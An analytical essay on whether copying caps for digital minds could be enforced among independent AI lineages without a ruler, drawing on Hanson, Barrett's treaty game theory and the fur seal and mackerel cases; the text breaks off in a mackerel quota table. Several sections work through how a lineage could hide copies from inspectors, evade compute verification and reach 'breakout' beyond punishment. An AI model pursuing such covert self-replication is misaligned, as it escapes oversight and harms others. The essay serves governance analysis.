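# Limits on copying digital minds: could independent AI agents enforce them without a central authority?

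## What a cap on copying would limit, and why anyone would want one

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It may be an artificial intelligence or an emulation, which is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Anyone who has the file and a suitable machine can start the same mind a second time. Each separately running instance is a copy, a saved file that is not running is a stored copy, and all the copies descended from one original make up a lineage. Since the 1990s, a handful of writers have argued that populations of digital minds could grow far faster than any human population has, enough to crowd out their neighbours and impoverish themselves. An obvious remedy is a copying cap, an agreed limit on how many copies run, how fast they multiply or how much computing power they use, but it is much less clear who would enforce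 it.

None of this requires deciding whether software can be conscious. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts a system as a digital mind if it shows enough of certain outward traits, such as goals that stay consistent, a stable personality, or the ability to learn. By that definition, Shiller thinks hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, give or take several orders of magnitude. Hardware on that scale is already on its way. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in its series *Economic impact of AI* that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once if the agents used the most capable models, and billions if they used efficient open ones.

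A digital mind that copies itself gets an exact duplicate that is trained and ready to work the same day, while a human parent waits about twenty years for a new worker, who is a different person. The copy's experiences diverge from the original's only after the copying. Hardware and money limit how fast this can happen. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that manufacturers can keep building hardware quickly for as long as its output pays for its cost, so population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen in a fraction of one human lifetime. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged about nine children per family for a century, which multiplies a population roughly four and a half times per generation. A lineage of digital minds that doubled every month would grow by the same factor in a little over nine weeks.

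### Hanson's argument

The economist Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, worked out what this would do to wages. He assumed that emulations, which he called uploads, would arrive before human-level AI. The opposite has happened, but most of his argument applies to both because it is about copyable workers.

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who neither wants nor objects to having copies of herself. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, meaning that its wages and any starting savings would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy may not need savings, because a lender can advance the price of the hardware and the copy can repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the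 wage a little, so she keeps agreeing until the wage falls to her minimum.

Other lawyers have different minimums, though. Suppose the going rate is $100,000 a year. Ann would be willing to live as a copy earning $60,000, Beth would accept $30,000, and Cleo refuses to copy herself at any wage. Ann and Beth both copy themselves until the rate falls to $60,000, then Beth alone continues until it reaches $30,000. By then, most contract lawyers are copies of Beth, and Cleo must work for $30,000 or leave the profession. Moving to a trade in which no digital mind has trained would protect her only briefly, because a lineage with a low enough minimum can borrow money to learn it.

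Hanson's result required only a few lineages like Beth's, which he defined in a footnote as enough that they could not conspire to keep their wages high. A copying cap is an open agreement to do the same. Hanson also expected some lineages to control prices by centralizing their decisions about copying, so that no single copy was free to make more, which would already be a cap within a lineage.

If nobody conspires to stop wages from falling, Hanson saw two possible floors. The first is set by values, when almost nobody capable thinks a copy is worth making at the prevailing wage. The second is subsistence, where a worker any poorer would produce too little to pay for its own hardware. He doubted that the first would hold for long, because copying preserves values almost perfectly and the lineages most willing to accept hard lives would soon supply most of the population. Lenders would speed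 this up by seeking out the candidates most likely to repay. Values look like an even weaker floor for AI systems, since a developer may be able to build a mind that accepts any wage above its running costs.

Over many rounds of copying, Hanson expected selection to favour lineages that earn the best long-term return on everything they invest in, whether copies, skills or rest. Lineages reluctant to copy would shrink as a share of the population, while those that copied for its own sake would grow for a while and then go broke. He therefore expected pleasures that do not pay for themselves to disappear, but he did not predict the greatest possible poverty. He also expected the survivors to be casual about deletion, and to regard the end of a short-lived copy as something like forgetting a drunken evening, because such minds could take profitable gambles that others would refuse.

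Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, are more pessimistic than Hanson, expecting that whatever reproduces best in the very short run will dominate the future if evolution is unregulated. The difference seems to depend on who pays for the copies. Hanson's reckless copier loses because it runs out of money, but that limit fails if the copier can live on public support or stolen machines.

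Shiller raises a different doubt, expecting compute (the computing power every running copy needs) to be plentiful enough for most purposes, so that demand for digital minds would limit their numbers before hardware did. That may well be right for companions and office software that people buy. It is less reassuring about a lineage that copies itself for its own purposes, because the demand for copies then comes from the lineage itself.

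### Who would want a limit

Cleo would want a cap on copying, and so might anyone whose income or influence depends on a count of heads. Shulman and Bostrom consider the common proposal of a basic income for people whom AI puts out of work. If digital minds have as good a claim to it as humans, a fast-copying population soon exhausts the budget. Equal payments would have to fall towards what a digital mind needs to keep running, which is less than a human needs to eat. Humans would do no better if payments went wherever they did the most good, since the money that buys one person a day of life might buy a digital mind a year. A lineage that can afford enough copies can also outvote everyone else and then rewrite the property laws. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds loyal to a cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or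 regulate the production.

To test whether such rules would wrong digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom apply the idea to humans. They think human societies would also restrict reproduction if people could pour garden debris into a reactor and take out a baby every few minutes. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to support each child, or obtain a permit from a fixed quota, and someone who duplicated himself might have to share his single vote with the duplicates. These measures are sensible, but each needs an office to hold the bonds, issue the permits or keep the electoral roll.

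Hanson doubted that anything had gone wrong. He expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell, and people who owned shares in the new economy could stop working and still get richer. The crowded lineages would be poor by choice, because they would prefer many poorer copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children over a life of leisure. If voters insisted on action, he thought politicians should tax copies and compensate the losers rather than forbid copying.

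The comparison with parents in one way understates the case for copying, because no child agrees to be born, whereas a fresh copy has the mind that made the decision. But this defence covers only those who choose, not Cleo, whose wage fell because of what Beth did. Hanson's remedy for her is a tax, which again needs a collector, and he admitted that political systems often fail to reach such bargains even when everyone could gain. Bostrom and Shulman also distrust the consent itself, because an unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, and a developer might have engineered the compliance.

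### Copies, growth or compute

The most natural cap, on the number of copies, is easy to get around because a lineage can add computing power without adding copies. Suppose lineages A and B agree to run no more than 100 copies each, and that one copy thinking at human speed uses one unit of compute. If A then acquires 1,000 units, it can run each of its 100 copies ten times as fast. Shulman and Bostrom cite a later estimate by Hanson that cost rises almost in proportion to speed, up to speeds well beyond the human, so A now gets about 1,000 years of thinking out of every calendar year. An inspector who counts copies would still find 100. A could also replace its copies with ten minds that use 100 units each, which would put it far below the limit. Shulman and Bostrom see no reason why minds should stay near human size, and the range they describe runs from insect-like minds to ones that compute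 more than all of present humanity.

A limit on numbers can still address worries about elections or welfare budgets, because votes and stipends are allotted per head. It does little about worries over labour, hardware or power. It also assumes that people agree on what counts as one head. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several candidates, including the model, the running instance and the single thread of conversation, and notes that one chip can serve many conversations in parallel. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself for one job, which could count as one agent or seventeen.

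A cap on the rate of growth is aimed more directly at the fall in living standards. If the total supply of compute grows by a fraction r each year and the number of copies by a fraction g, then after t years

compute per copy = (starting amount) × ((1 + r) / (1 + g))^t

Each copy's share stays constant when g equals r and shrinks when g is larger. With copies growing at 50% a year and compute at 20%, each copy has about a tenth of its original share after ten years. Setting the permitted g at or below r prevents this. But checking a growth rate requires counting the copies at least twice, so this limit has all the difficulties of the headcount, and A can still run its copies faster. A uniform rate also fixes the parties' relative sizes, so a lineage that joins with 1% of the population keeps 1% permanently, which gives latecomers little reason to sign.

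Capping compute closes the loophole in A's case, because fast minds and large minds both use more of it. Its weakness is technical progress. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, faster than the price of compute ever fell. Much of the drop must therefore come from something other than cheaper chips, presumably better models and software, and that part lets a fixed amount of compute support more capable minds every year. If all parties improve together, the balance between them holds even as the population grows, but a party that finds a large improvement and keeps it secret can pull ahead without breaking any rule. A compute cap would need revising, probably often, but it is the hardest of these limits to evade by rearranging the minds under it.

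### With or without a ruler

The straightforward way to enforce any of these limits is through a central authority. The philosopher Bostrom coined the term "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can block any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom thinks some coordination problems, including harmful evolutionary competition, may have no solution without one. But he also warns that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too, because a singleton, unlike a state, has no neighbours that might overtake it, take in its emigrants or set it a better example.

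That danger is the main reason to look for an alternative. Under decentralized enforcement, the parties themselves detect and punish breaches, with no authority above them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* treats strong multilateral coordination of this kind as a distinct way to stop competition from leading to a future almost nobody would have chosen. One of its examples, from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, is the fishery at Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers there limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They policed the scheme themselves. The case is encouraging, but an undeclared copy of a digital mind would be harder to detect than a boat in the wrong place.

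Mutual enforcement can be hard to distinguish from a singleton. Bostrom allows that a moral code could be a singleton, even with nobody in charge, if everyone followed it and it prescribed enough to coordinate the whole world's actions. Such a code could spread by telling its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough agents accepted it and could check on one another, the holdouts would do better by joining, and the code would spread to everyone. A perfectly successful system of mutual enforcement might therefore become the singleton it was meant to replace. Assadi runs into the same difficulty and cannot say whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or many.

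Part of the dispute is about terms. Here, decentralized enforcement means that there are several independent parties, each with its own compute and its own means of punishing the others, and no superior that can overrule them. Enforcement can be decentralized even if everyone belongs to the agreement, as long as nobody else would enforce it if the parties stopped. Each party may be hierarchical internally, and many would be. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that selection would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thinks such groups could threaten human values but could also make global coordination easier. They would at least reduce the number of parties that need to agree.

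Sceptics argue that parties like these could not hold one another to a cap, and that only a powerful singleton could enforce one. Agents that compete will use whatever compute they can get. Outsiders may notice that a rival has bought a lot of hardware, but they can't see what it runs there, and the rival can buy machines for a permitted purpose and convert them later. To rule this out, the others would have to inspect every computer down to the physical circuits, and anyone who could do that to everyone would be close to ruling them. Opponents of this view answer that a cap could work as ordinary law does, by catching enough offenders to deter most of the rest, and that a society can tolerate some theft. The sceptics reply that hidden copies, unlike thieves, could double in number every month. If a hidden lineage began at 1% of the combined size of all the others, and found the hardware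 to keep doubling monthly while they stayed the same size, it would overtake them in the seventh month.

Hanson wrote in 1994 that without a world government or strong multilateral agreements, a ban on uploads would merely shift their development to another country. Even under a world government, he thought, covert copying might continue, perhaps hidden by cryptography. He also feared that pirates would steal one copy and run millions in secret, so some of the copies might not be the lineage's own doing. If he was right, a ruler would have to find hidden copies just as a group of equals would. The ruler has a clearer advantage after finding them, because it can decide alone to punish, whereas independent parties must each be willing to take on the burden of punishing a cheat when they could leave the job to somebody else.

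## Why each party gains by breaking the cap

A lineage under a copying cap is in much the same position as a herdsman on the shared pasture in Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herdsman who adds a cow keeps all the proceeds from it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so each herdsman keeps adding cows until there is nothing left to graze.

Suppose ten equal lineages have agreed to run 100 copies each, and each earns 100 a month under the cap. An extra batch of copies would bring its owner 60 a month, but would also lower wages, costing each of the ten lineages 10. A lineage that breaks the cap alone gains 60, loses 10 and ends up with 150. If all ten break it, each gains 60, loses 100 and ends up with 60. All ten therefore do better with the cap, yet any one of them can earn 50 more by breaking it, whatever the other nine do.

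Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Firms can escape it by signing a contract that a court will enforce. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) points out in a study of environmental treaties that countries have no such court. Their agreements must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must be better off complying. The same is true of agreements between lineages with no ruler above them.

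### How much detection a cap needs

If the ten lineages met only once, they would all cheat. But a cap runs month after month, which gives the others time to catch a cheat and respond. Let each agent earn c per period by complying, d by cheating and u once the others have punished it. In the example, c is 100, d is 150, and u is 60 if the others punish it by abandoning the cap too. Let p be the chance that the others catch a cheat in any one period, and let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of next period's income. With monthly periods and δ = 0.99, income a year away is worth about 89% of income now.

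Complying for ever is worth c + δc + δ²c + …, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). A cheat collects d straight away. Then, with probability p, the others catch it and it earns u in every later period. Otherwise it is free to carry on. If V is the value of cheating, then

V = d + δ[p × u/(1 − δ) + (1 − p) × V]

Solving for V, and requiring that it be no greater than c/(1 − δ), gives the condition under which the cap holds:

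δp(c − u) ≥ (1 − δ)(d − c)

The left side of the condition grows with the chance of getting caught and the loss that follows, while the right side grows with the temptation to cheat and shrinks as the agents become more patient. The number of agents, N, does not appear in the condition, although it may affect c, d and u.

For the ten lineages the condition is 0.99 × p × 40 ≥ 0.01 × 50, so p must be at least 1.3% a month. Inspectors could meet this standard even if they took more than six years, on average, to catch a cheat, because a patient lineage has so many years of income to lose. The hopeful view that a cap could work as ordinary law does is based on this calculation.

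The result depends on punishment lasting forever. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) considers climate treaties in which the parties forgive an offender after T periods of punishment and start again. In the notation used here, forgiving after T periods multiplies the left side of the condition by 1 − δ^T. If the ten lineages forgive after a year, they need an 11% chance of catching a cheat each month instead of 1.3%. Impatience also raises the required chance, to 14% if punishment is permanent but δ is 0.9. A competent group of inspectors might still meet these standards.

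### When the hidden gain grows

So far the cheat has earned the same extra 50 every month. A secret fishing boat might work like that, but hidden copies can pay for more hidden copies. Let the cheat's gain multiply by G each period. After k periods the gain is (d − c) × G^k. The chance that nobody has caught the cheat by then is (1 − p)^k, and discounting shrinks the value by δ^k. The expected gain from cheating is therefore

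(d − c) × (1 + x + x² + x³ + …), where x = δ(1 − p)G

When x is below 1, the sum converges to (d − c)/(1 − x), and a large enough punishment can outweigh it. When x is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, so no punishment of fixed size will deter cheating.

If the hidden population doubles every month, G is 2. With δ = 0.99, x falls below 1 only if the detection probability p exceeds 1 − 1/1.98, or about 49.5%. Deterrence becomes possible above that threshold, but with the punishment available to the ten lineages, p must be about 50.1%. Deterring cheating that doubles monthly therefore requires a detection probability roughly forty times as high as deterring steady cheating does.

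Slower-growing lineages are much easier to deter. At the same δ, deterrence requires a detection chance of at least 10% a month for a lineage that doubles in six months, 4.7% for one that doubles in a year, and 1.9% for one that doubles in two years. Deterrence depends on how likely the others are to catch the cheat within one doubling.

This is an illustration, not a forecast, since no population doubles forever. G depends on the hidden hardware a cheat can get. A lineage with a warehouse of idle machines can double as fast as it can load them, while one that has to buy chips discreetly grows only as fast as it can buy them. When a lineage runs out of machines, G drops to 1 and the ordinary condition applies again.

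The chance of exposure, p, is also unlikely to stay the same as the hidden population grows. Suppose the cheat spreads its copies over separate sites, and each site has an independent 1% chance of exposure every month. The monthly risk is then 47% with 64 sites and 72% with 128. Each doubling of the sites squares the chance of staying hidden for another month, and that drop soon outweighs the doubled gain, so under this assumption a large enough punishment would always deter cheating.

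Real hiding places may not behave like this. Large ones do use a lot of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common AI processor, draw about 130 megawatts. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors would have more trouble with work spread over many small clusters.

### Breakout

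The growth condition assumes that the others can still punish the cheat whenever they find it. That assumption fails at breakout, the point at which the cheat has grown too strong for them to punish. A cheat that expects to reach breakout has little reason to fear u.

In the earlier example of ten lineages with 100 copies each, breakout could take ten months. Suppose one lineage starts a single hidden copy, and its hidden population doubles every month. Breakout comes when the cheat has more copies than the other nine lineages combined, which is 900. After nine months it has 612 copies, including its 100 declared ones, and after ten months it has 1,124.

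Defying everyone else might take more than a bare majority of copies, but even if it took twice as many as the others have combined, breakout would come only one doubling later. Adding more parties doesn't delay it much either. With a hundred lineages in the agreement instead of ten, the cheat would need fourteen doublings.

A 1.3% monthly chance of detection was enough to deter steady cheating, but a cheat that doubles every month would still have an 88% chance of completing all ten doublings unseen. At 10% a month, its chance is still 35%. To bring that below 1%, the others would need about a 37% chance of catching the cheat at each doubling, and if they caught it in the ninth month, they would have very little time to respond.

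A party can also get close to breakout without breaking any rule. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival countries that comply with an agreement to stop advancing their AI systems. The visible gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding computing power. The more computing power a country has, the faster it could catch up if it restarted in secret, so the other side has less and less time to respond, and eventually cooperation can fail. The visible lead is therefore a poor guide to how long an agreement will last. In the model, the date of failure depends most on how fast computing power grows and how much monitoring costs.

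A cap on the number of running copies would have the same weakness. A lineage that may run 100 copies but owns machines for 1,600 could complete four doublings as quickly as it can load the files. Capping compute would remove most of this reserve, but it might not remove all of it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with limited compute. Countries might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, which would be difficult to verify.

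### Whether the others would punish

Catching a party that breaks the cap achieves nothing if nobody is willing to act. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies this problem for countries that share a natural resource. The paper is about reducing pollution, but its reasoning applies to any restraint that burdens one party and benefits them all, including running fewer copies.

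In the simplest version, each country's benefit rises in proportion to the total restraint, and its cost rises with the square of its own restraint. FAO gives an example with ten countries. If each looks after itself, each earns 3,800. If all ten do what is best for the group, each earns 20,000. Under the same formula, a country that cheats while the other nine keep their word earns 36,200. Cheating therefore gains a country 16,200 a period, the same amount it loses each period if the agreement collapses.

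In this model the two amounts are equal for any number of countries. If the others are certain to notice a breach, the deterrence condition reduces to δ ≥ 1 − δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Two hundred countries could keep such an agreement as easily as two if each threatens to give up restraint for good after a single breach and values the next period at least half as much as the present one.

Barrett did not find the threat believable. Once a country has cheated, punishing it leaves all ten countries on 3,800, including the nine that did nothing wrong. All ten would be better off if the nine forgave the cheat and everyone returned to 20,000. They are free to agree to this, and the cheat knows it. A self-enforcing agreement must therefore be renegotiation-proof, meaning that once someone has cheated, the punishers must prefer punishing to forgiving.

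Barrett (1997) works this out with a simple game in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. In a version adapted to copying, each lineage that keeps to the cap gives up 4 points a month, and its restraint brings 3 points to every lineage, including itself. If two lineages both comply, each earns 6 − 4 = 2. Under a strategy known as "Getting-Even", a lineage that cheats for a month must comply the next month while the other ignores the cap. The injured lineage then earns 3 that month instead of the usual 2, so it has no reason to let the offender off.

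With a third lineage, each earns 9 − 4 = 5 when all three comply. If one cheats and then makes amends, the other two earn only 3 each while they punish it. They would rather return to earning 5 immediately, so their threat to punish is not credible. In this version of the game, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation is one plus the ratio of the cost to the benefit, rounded down. With a cost of 4 and a benefit of 3, that is two lineages. With a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, it is 150, but each lineage then gives up 149 to receive 150.

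The repeated version of the pollution model has a similar limit. Here each unit of restraint costs a fixed amount k (Barrett's own letter is d), and its benefit shrinks as the total rises. The benefit of more restraint reaches zero when the total is a, and b measures how steeply it falls. Full cooperation can then survive among at most

N = min(ab/k − 1, 2ab/3k − 1/3)

countries. For a = 100, b = 1 and k = 0.99, the limit is 67. Lowering k to 0.65 raises it to 102, but in the table that FAO prints, the gains from cooperation then fall by more than half, after an adjustment for the size of the group. Barrett concluded that large groups can sustain full cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

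"Little" here means little relative to the cost of restraint. In the same table, multiplying both a and k by ten raises the gains a hundredfold but leaves the limit at 67. With that reading, the result fits both the fur seal treaty of 1911, which had only four parties, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which by one estimate the United States would have gained from carrying out alone, as FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* reports.

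A copying cap looks like a hard case by this standard. If it kept wages from falling to subsistence, the gains would be very large, and the theory would predict that parties could enforce it on one another only if there were few of them. There might be few, if most digital minds belonged to large lineages that each acted as a single party. The punishment could also be better designed. Barrett's punishers hurt themselves because they can punish only by abandoning their own restraint. Penalties aimed at the offender alone, such as refusing to trade with it or cutting off its electricity, might hurt the punishers much less. Barrett thought trade sanctions could sustain cooperation in cases where the threat to abandon restraint could not.

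Barrett also considered cheating a smaller problem than refusing to join. In his model, the worst a member can do is behave as if it had left, so any treaty that deters countries from leaving also deters them from cheating. Harstad argues that cheating can be more tempting than staying out. When a country stays out from the beginning, the members adjust and do less, but when a member cheats, the others keep contributing in full until they notice. Barrett's argument works when breaches are visible, but a lineage with hidden copies can benefit from the delay Harstad describes.

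### Refusing to join

Free riding, or benefiting from others' restraint without showing the same restraint, does damage even if nobody cheats. In the example from FAO, suppose each of the ten countries may join or stay out, and those that join always keep their word. If two countries form an agreement, each earns 4,000, slightly more than the 3,800 it would earn with no agreement, but the eight outsiders each earn 4,600 while restraining themselves no more than before. A third country loses nothing by joining, since it would also earn 4,600 inside. A fourth would earn 5,600 inside and 6,200 outside, so it stays out. The agreement therefore stops at three members, and the ten countries together earn 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

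The finding that voluntary agreements stay small whenever there is much to gain depends on an assumption about costs, though many economists took it as a general law. Karp and Simon (2012) showed this in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*. In the earlier models, the extra cost of one more unit of restraint either stayed constant or rose at a steady or increasing rate. When it rises this way and benefits are proportional to total restraint, agreements have at most three members. But if the extra cost levels off at the right point, an agreement of any size can be stable, even when the gains are large.

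The reason is that when a country joins, the existing members take its interests into account and restrain themselves further. If further restraint has become easy by then, they restrain themselves much more, which can make up for the newcomer's own sacrifice. Something similar might happen with copies if, for example, a lineage that had already reorganized its work around a few large minds could give up more copies with little further loss.

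The costs have to level off very sharply, though. In Karp and Simon's simplest example, a ten-member agreement becomes stable when the cost curve is 64 times flatter beyond the critical point than before it. They caution against optimism because such cost curves may be hard to bring about in practice. Their result also concerns only who joins, so it doesn't make parties any more willing to punish a cheat afterwards.

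Foresight might also hold larger agreements together. Harstad describes a version of the joining game in which countries can leave but not return, and each considers what the rest will do once it has gone. An agreement of three is stable, as before, but an agreement of four is not, because one country can leave and the other three will stay. With five, a country that leaves can expect another to follow, reducing the agreement to three, so all five prefer to stay. The next stable sizes are 8, 13 and 20. Digital minds might be good at this calculation, but it relies on everyone believing that everyone else has done it too.

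### Selection for those who copy

All of these models treat the parties as fixed, but in a population that copies itself, those that hold back become a smaller share. Hardin rejected appeals to conscience as a way of limiting human numbers for this reason. Some people will respond to such an appeal and have fewer children, while others will ignore it. If children take after their parents at all, whether through genes or upbringing, the share of people who respond will shrink with each generation until such restraint disappears.

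Among digital minds, the same could happen within a few years. Suppose two lineages start at the same size, and one keeps to its limit while the other exceeds it by growing 5% a month. After five years, the restrained lineage makes up about 5% of their combined population, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Hardin concluded that people should agree to coerce one another. That works only if everyone can be coerced, and Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes what happens when some cannot be. Hanson's colonists spread from star to star by sending out "seeds", each of which can found a colony that builds more seeds. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights at the frontier, partly because the leading seeds travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so whoever reaches a star first gets it.

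Under those conditions, the colonists at the very front will be those that travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. Colonists with other priorities may have existed at the start, but they will have fallen behind. Travelling this fast causes such heavy losses that, on average, only one of all the seeds launched from a colony survives to found another. The growth at each star therefore goes into replacing what was lost on the way.

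The argument holds only if the colonists' values vary or can change, each colony is free to act on its own values, and the expansion lasts long enough for selection to take effect. These conditions would not apply to a cap on Earth at first, because its parties could reach one another's machines. They would apply if a lineage could move beyond the others' reach and keep copying itself there.

One good reply to the pessimism about values is that digital minds can prevent most mutation. They can compare redundant copies of a file and use error-correcting codes, which add extra digits so that a machine can detect and repair damage. A lineage that values restraint, art, or the welfare of others need not lose that value by accident, even after being copied a very large number of times.

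The other is that a lineage needs very little extra data to keep its values. A seed has to carry a mind, star maps and the designs for a whole industry. If all that takes up an exabyte (a billion gigabytes), a further gigabyte of instructions about what to do after the race adds one part in a billion. A lineage that cares about more than spreading can therefore spread almost as fast as one that cares about nothing else, and turn to its other purposes when there is no territory left to claim. The expansion of the universe leaves only a finite number of galaxies within reach, so the race ends before such a small handicap can become decisive, as it eventually would with unlimited room.

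These replies are persuasive about values, but they give much less reason to expect a cap to hold. Error correction preserves a reckless lineage as faithfully as a restrained one, and it cannot remove differences that existed between lineages from the start. A lineage that protects its values by racing first and pursuing them later still copies itself as fast as it can in the meantime. Even if its intentions were good, the parties that kept to their limits would have to stop it while they still could.

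## Fisheries: the fur seal treaty of 1911 and the Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas

No government rules the open ocean, so countries that want to limit hunting or fishing there have to enforce the limits on one another. In the North Pacific, four governments stopped their ships from hunting fur seals at sea, and the herd recovered. Governments around the Northeast Atlantic have had much less success limiting mackerel fishing, although they all use the same stock estimates and publish their quotas.

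### The fur seal treaty

Northern fur seals come ashore each summer to breed on a few islands and spend most of the year at sea. In the nineteenth century the largest herd bred on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States acquired with Alaska in 1867, and others bred on Russian islands farther west. Sealers on land could pick out young males, and a herd can lose many of these without shrinking because one bull mates with dozens of females. Hunters at sea, mostly from Canada and Japan, could not be as selective. They killed large numbers of pregnant and nursing females, whose pups starved on the beaches, and they lost many of the seals they shot because the bodies sank.

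Rough estimates commonly put the Pribilof herd at two million seals at its height. By 1912 little more than 200,000 remained. FAO attributes the species' near-extinction to the growth of this hunting at sea, known as pelagic sealing.

Two earlier attempts to control the hunt had failed because each lacked a country whose ships took part in it. An international tribunal restricted American and British ships in 1893, but its rules did not bind Japan, whose sealers took up more of the hunt. In 1897 the United States, Japan and Russia signed a *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*, which could take effect only if Britain, then in charge of Canada's foreign relations, also joined. Britain refused, and the convention lapsed. If the other three had gone ahead without Britain, Canadian ships could have shot the seals they spared.

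All four finally signed a treaty in July 1911 that banned their citizens and ships from pelagic sealing in the North Pacific above the thirtieth parallel (*International Convention—Fur Seals*, 1911, in the American statute book). Naval officers of any party could seize an offending ship of any other, except inside another party's territorial waters. The ship's own country then held the trial, and the other parties had to hand over witnesses and evidence promptly (NOAA, *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911*, 1911). The four also closed their ports to pelagic sealers and their markets to skins taken at sea. Skins from the legal harvest carried an official mark.

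The treaty made one exception, for indigenous coastal hunters. They could keep hunting at sea in canoes with paddles or sails and small crews, as long as they used no firearms and did not work for anyone else. Because the exception covered only a method that could never grow into an industry, nobody had to set these hunters a quota or count their catch.

Canada and Japan had the most to give up, so the United States and Russia paid them for it. Canada and Japan each received 15% of the skins that the Americans and Russians took on land, and the United States advanced each of them $200,000 against its future share. Japan had a small breeding island and gave each of the other three countries 10% of the harvest there. The payments rose and fell with the herd. An American treaty with Britain from earlier in 1911 let the United States stop nearly all killing, and with it Canada's payments, if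 an official count found fewer than 100,000 seals (FCDO, 1911).

By the 1940s the Pribilof herd had grown to well over a million. The treaty was only partly responsible, because Congress also halted commercial killing on the islands for five years from 1912. But the halt on land would have achieved little if hunters had kept shooting females at sea.

Japan complained that the larger herd was eating fish its fleets wanted. It gave notice in 1940, and the treaty ended a year later. In 1957, the four parties replaced it with the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*, which kept the ban and set up a joint commission with one member from each. The convention lasted until 1984, when the US Senate did not approve another extension. By then, many Americans objected to killing seals for fur at all.

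### Which part did what

The ban moved the harvest to a few beaches, each controlled by one government. FAO describes this as replacing open access with a sole owner. A government that spared a female on its own beach could expect to benefit from her pups, whereas a captain who spared one at sea left her for the next ship to kill. Enforcement also became simpler, because almost any ship hunting seals at sea was breaking the rules and a patrol no longer had to find out how many it had taken.

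The payments gave Canada and Japan a reason to sign. Suppose that open hunting earned Canada, Japan and the United States 10 a year each, while a well-run harvest on land would earn 100. Canada and Japan would each lose 10 under a ban without payments. If the United States pays them 15 each, each gains 5 and the United States keeps 70. The bargain was possible only because hunting at sea wasted so many seals that the land harvest was worth more, which left a surplus to share.

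The right to seize ships dealt with individual captains, who might have kept hunting regardless of what their governments had signed. This right was fairly limited, because the captors could stop a ship but not punish its crew. Closed ports and marked skins also helped, since a captain who escaped the patrols still had to land and sell his catch.

To deter the governments themselves from breaking the treaty, the parties relied on the threat of losing the whole arrangement. FAO singles out the procedure in the 1957 version. If one party believed that another had broken the treaty and all four could not agree on a remedy, any of them could give notice, and the treaty would end for everybody nine months later. The 1911 treaty simply let any party end it for all of them on a year's notice after the first fifteen years. In the example above, if a breach brought down the treaty, Canada would lose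 5 a year and the United States 60. By Barrett's reckoning, a group of only four parties was also small enough for such a threat to be believable.

But the threat worked only on governments that still wanted the treaty. By 1940 Japan no longer did, and it could leave easily because a clause allowed any member to dissolve the agreement. A larger payment might have kept Japan in, although by then the dispute involved much more than seals.

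### Mackerel: the same advice, too many shares

Northeast Atlantic mackerel migrate through the waters of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland. They also cross international waters, where Russia has taken most of its catch. Each autumn the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises these governments, recommends a maximum catch for the following year. The governments agree that there should be a limit, but since 2010 they have not all agreed on how to divide it, so they have set their own quotas, alone or in small groups.

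The mackerel dispute began when the fish moved. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) reports that Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 in 2008, the Faroe Islands' from 14,062 in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011, and Greenland's from 62 in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014. Countries with a long history of mackerel fishing thought that history should count in setting quotas. The newcomers answered that the mackerel were now feeding in their waters.

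In 2014 the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands agreed on shares among themselves and left 15.6% for everyone else. Iceland, Greenland and Russia together took 26% of that year's catch.

ICES publishes its advice next to the sum of the quotas the governments declared. In the figures below, catches are in thousands of tonnes, and the spawning stock (the total weight of fish old enough to breed) is in millions of tonnes.

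| Year | Advised maximum | Sum of declared quotas | Quotas above advice | Catch | Spawning stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 81% | 1,024 | 8.7 |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 12% | 838 | 7.6 |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 18% | 1,032 | 6.4 |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 41% | 1,083 | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 49% | 1,047 | 5.3 |
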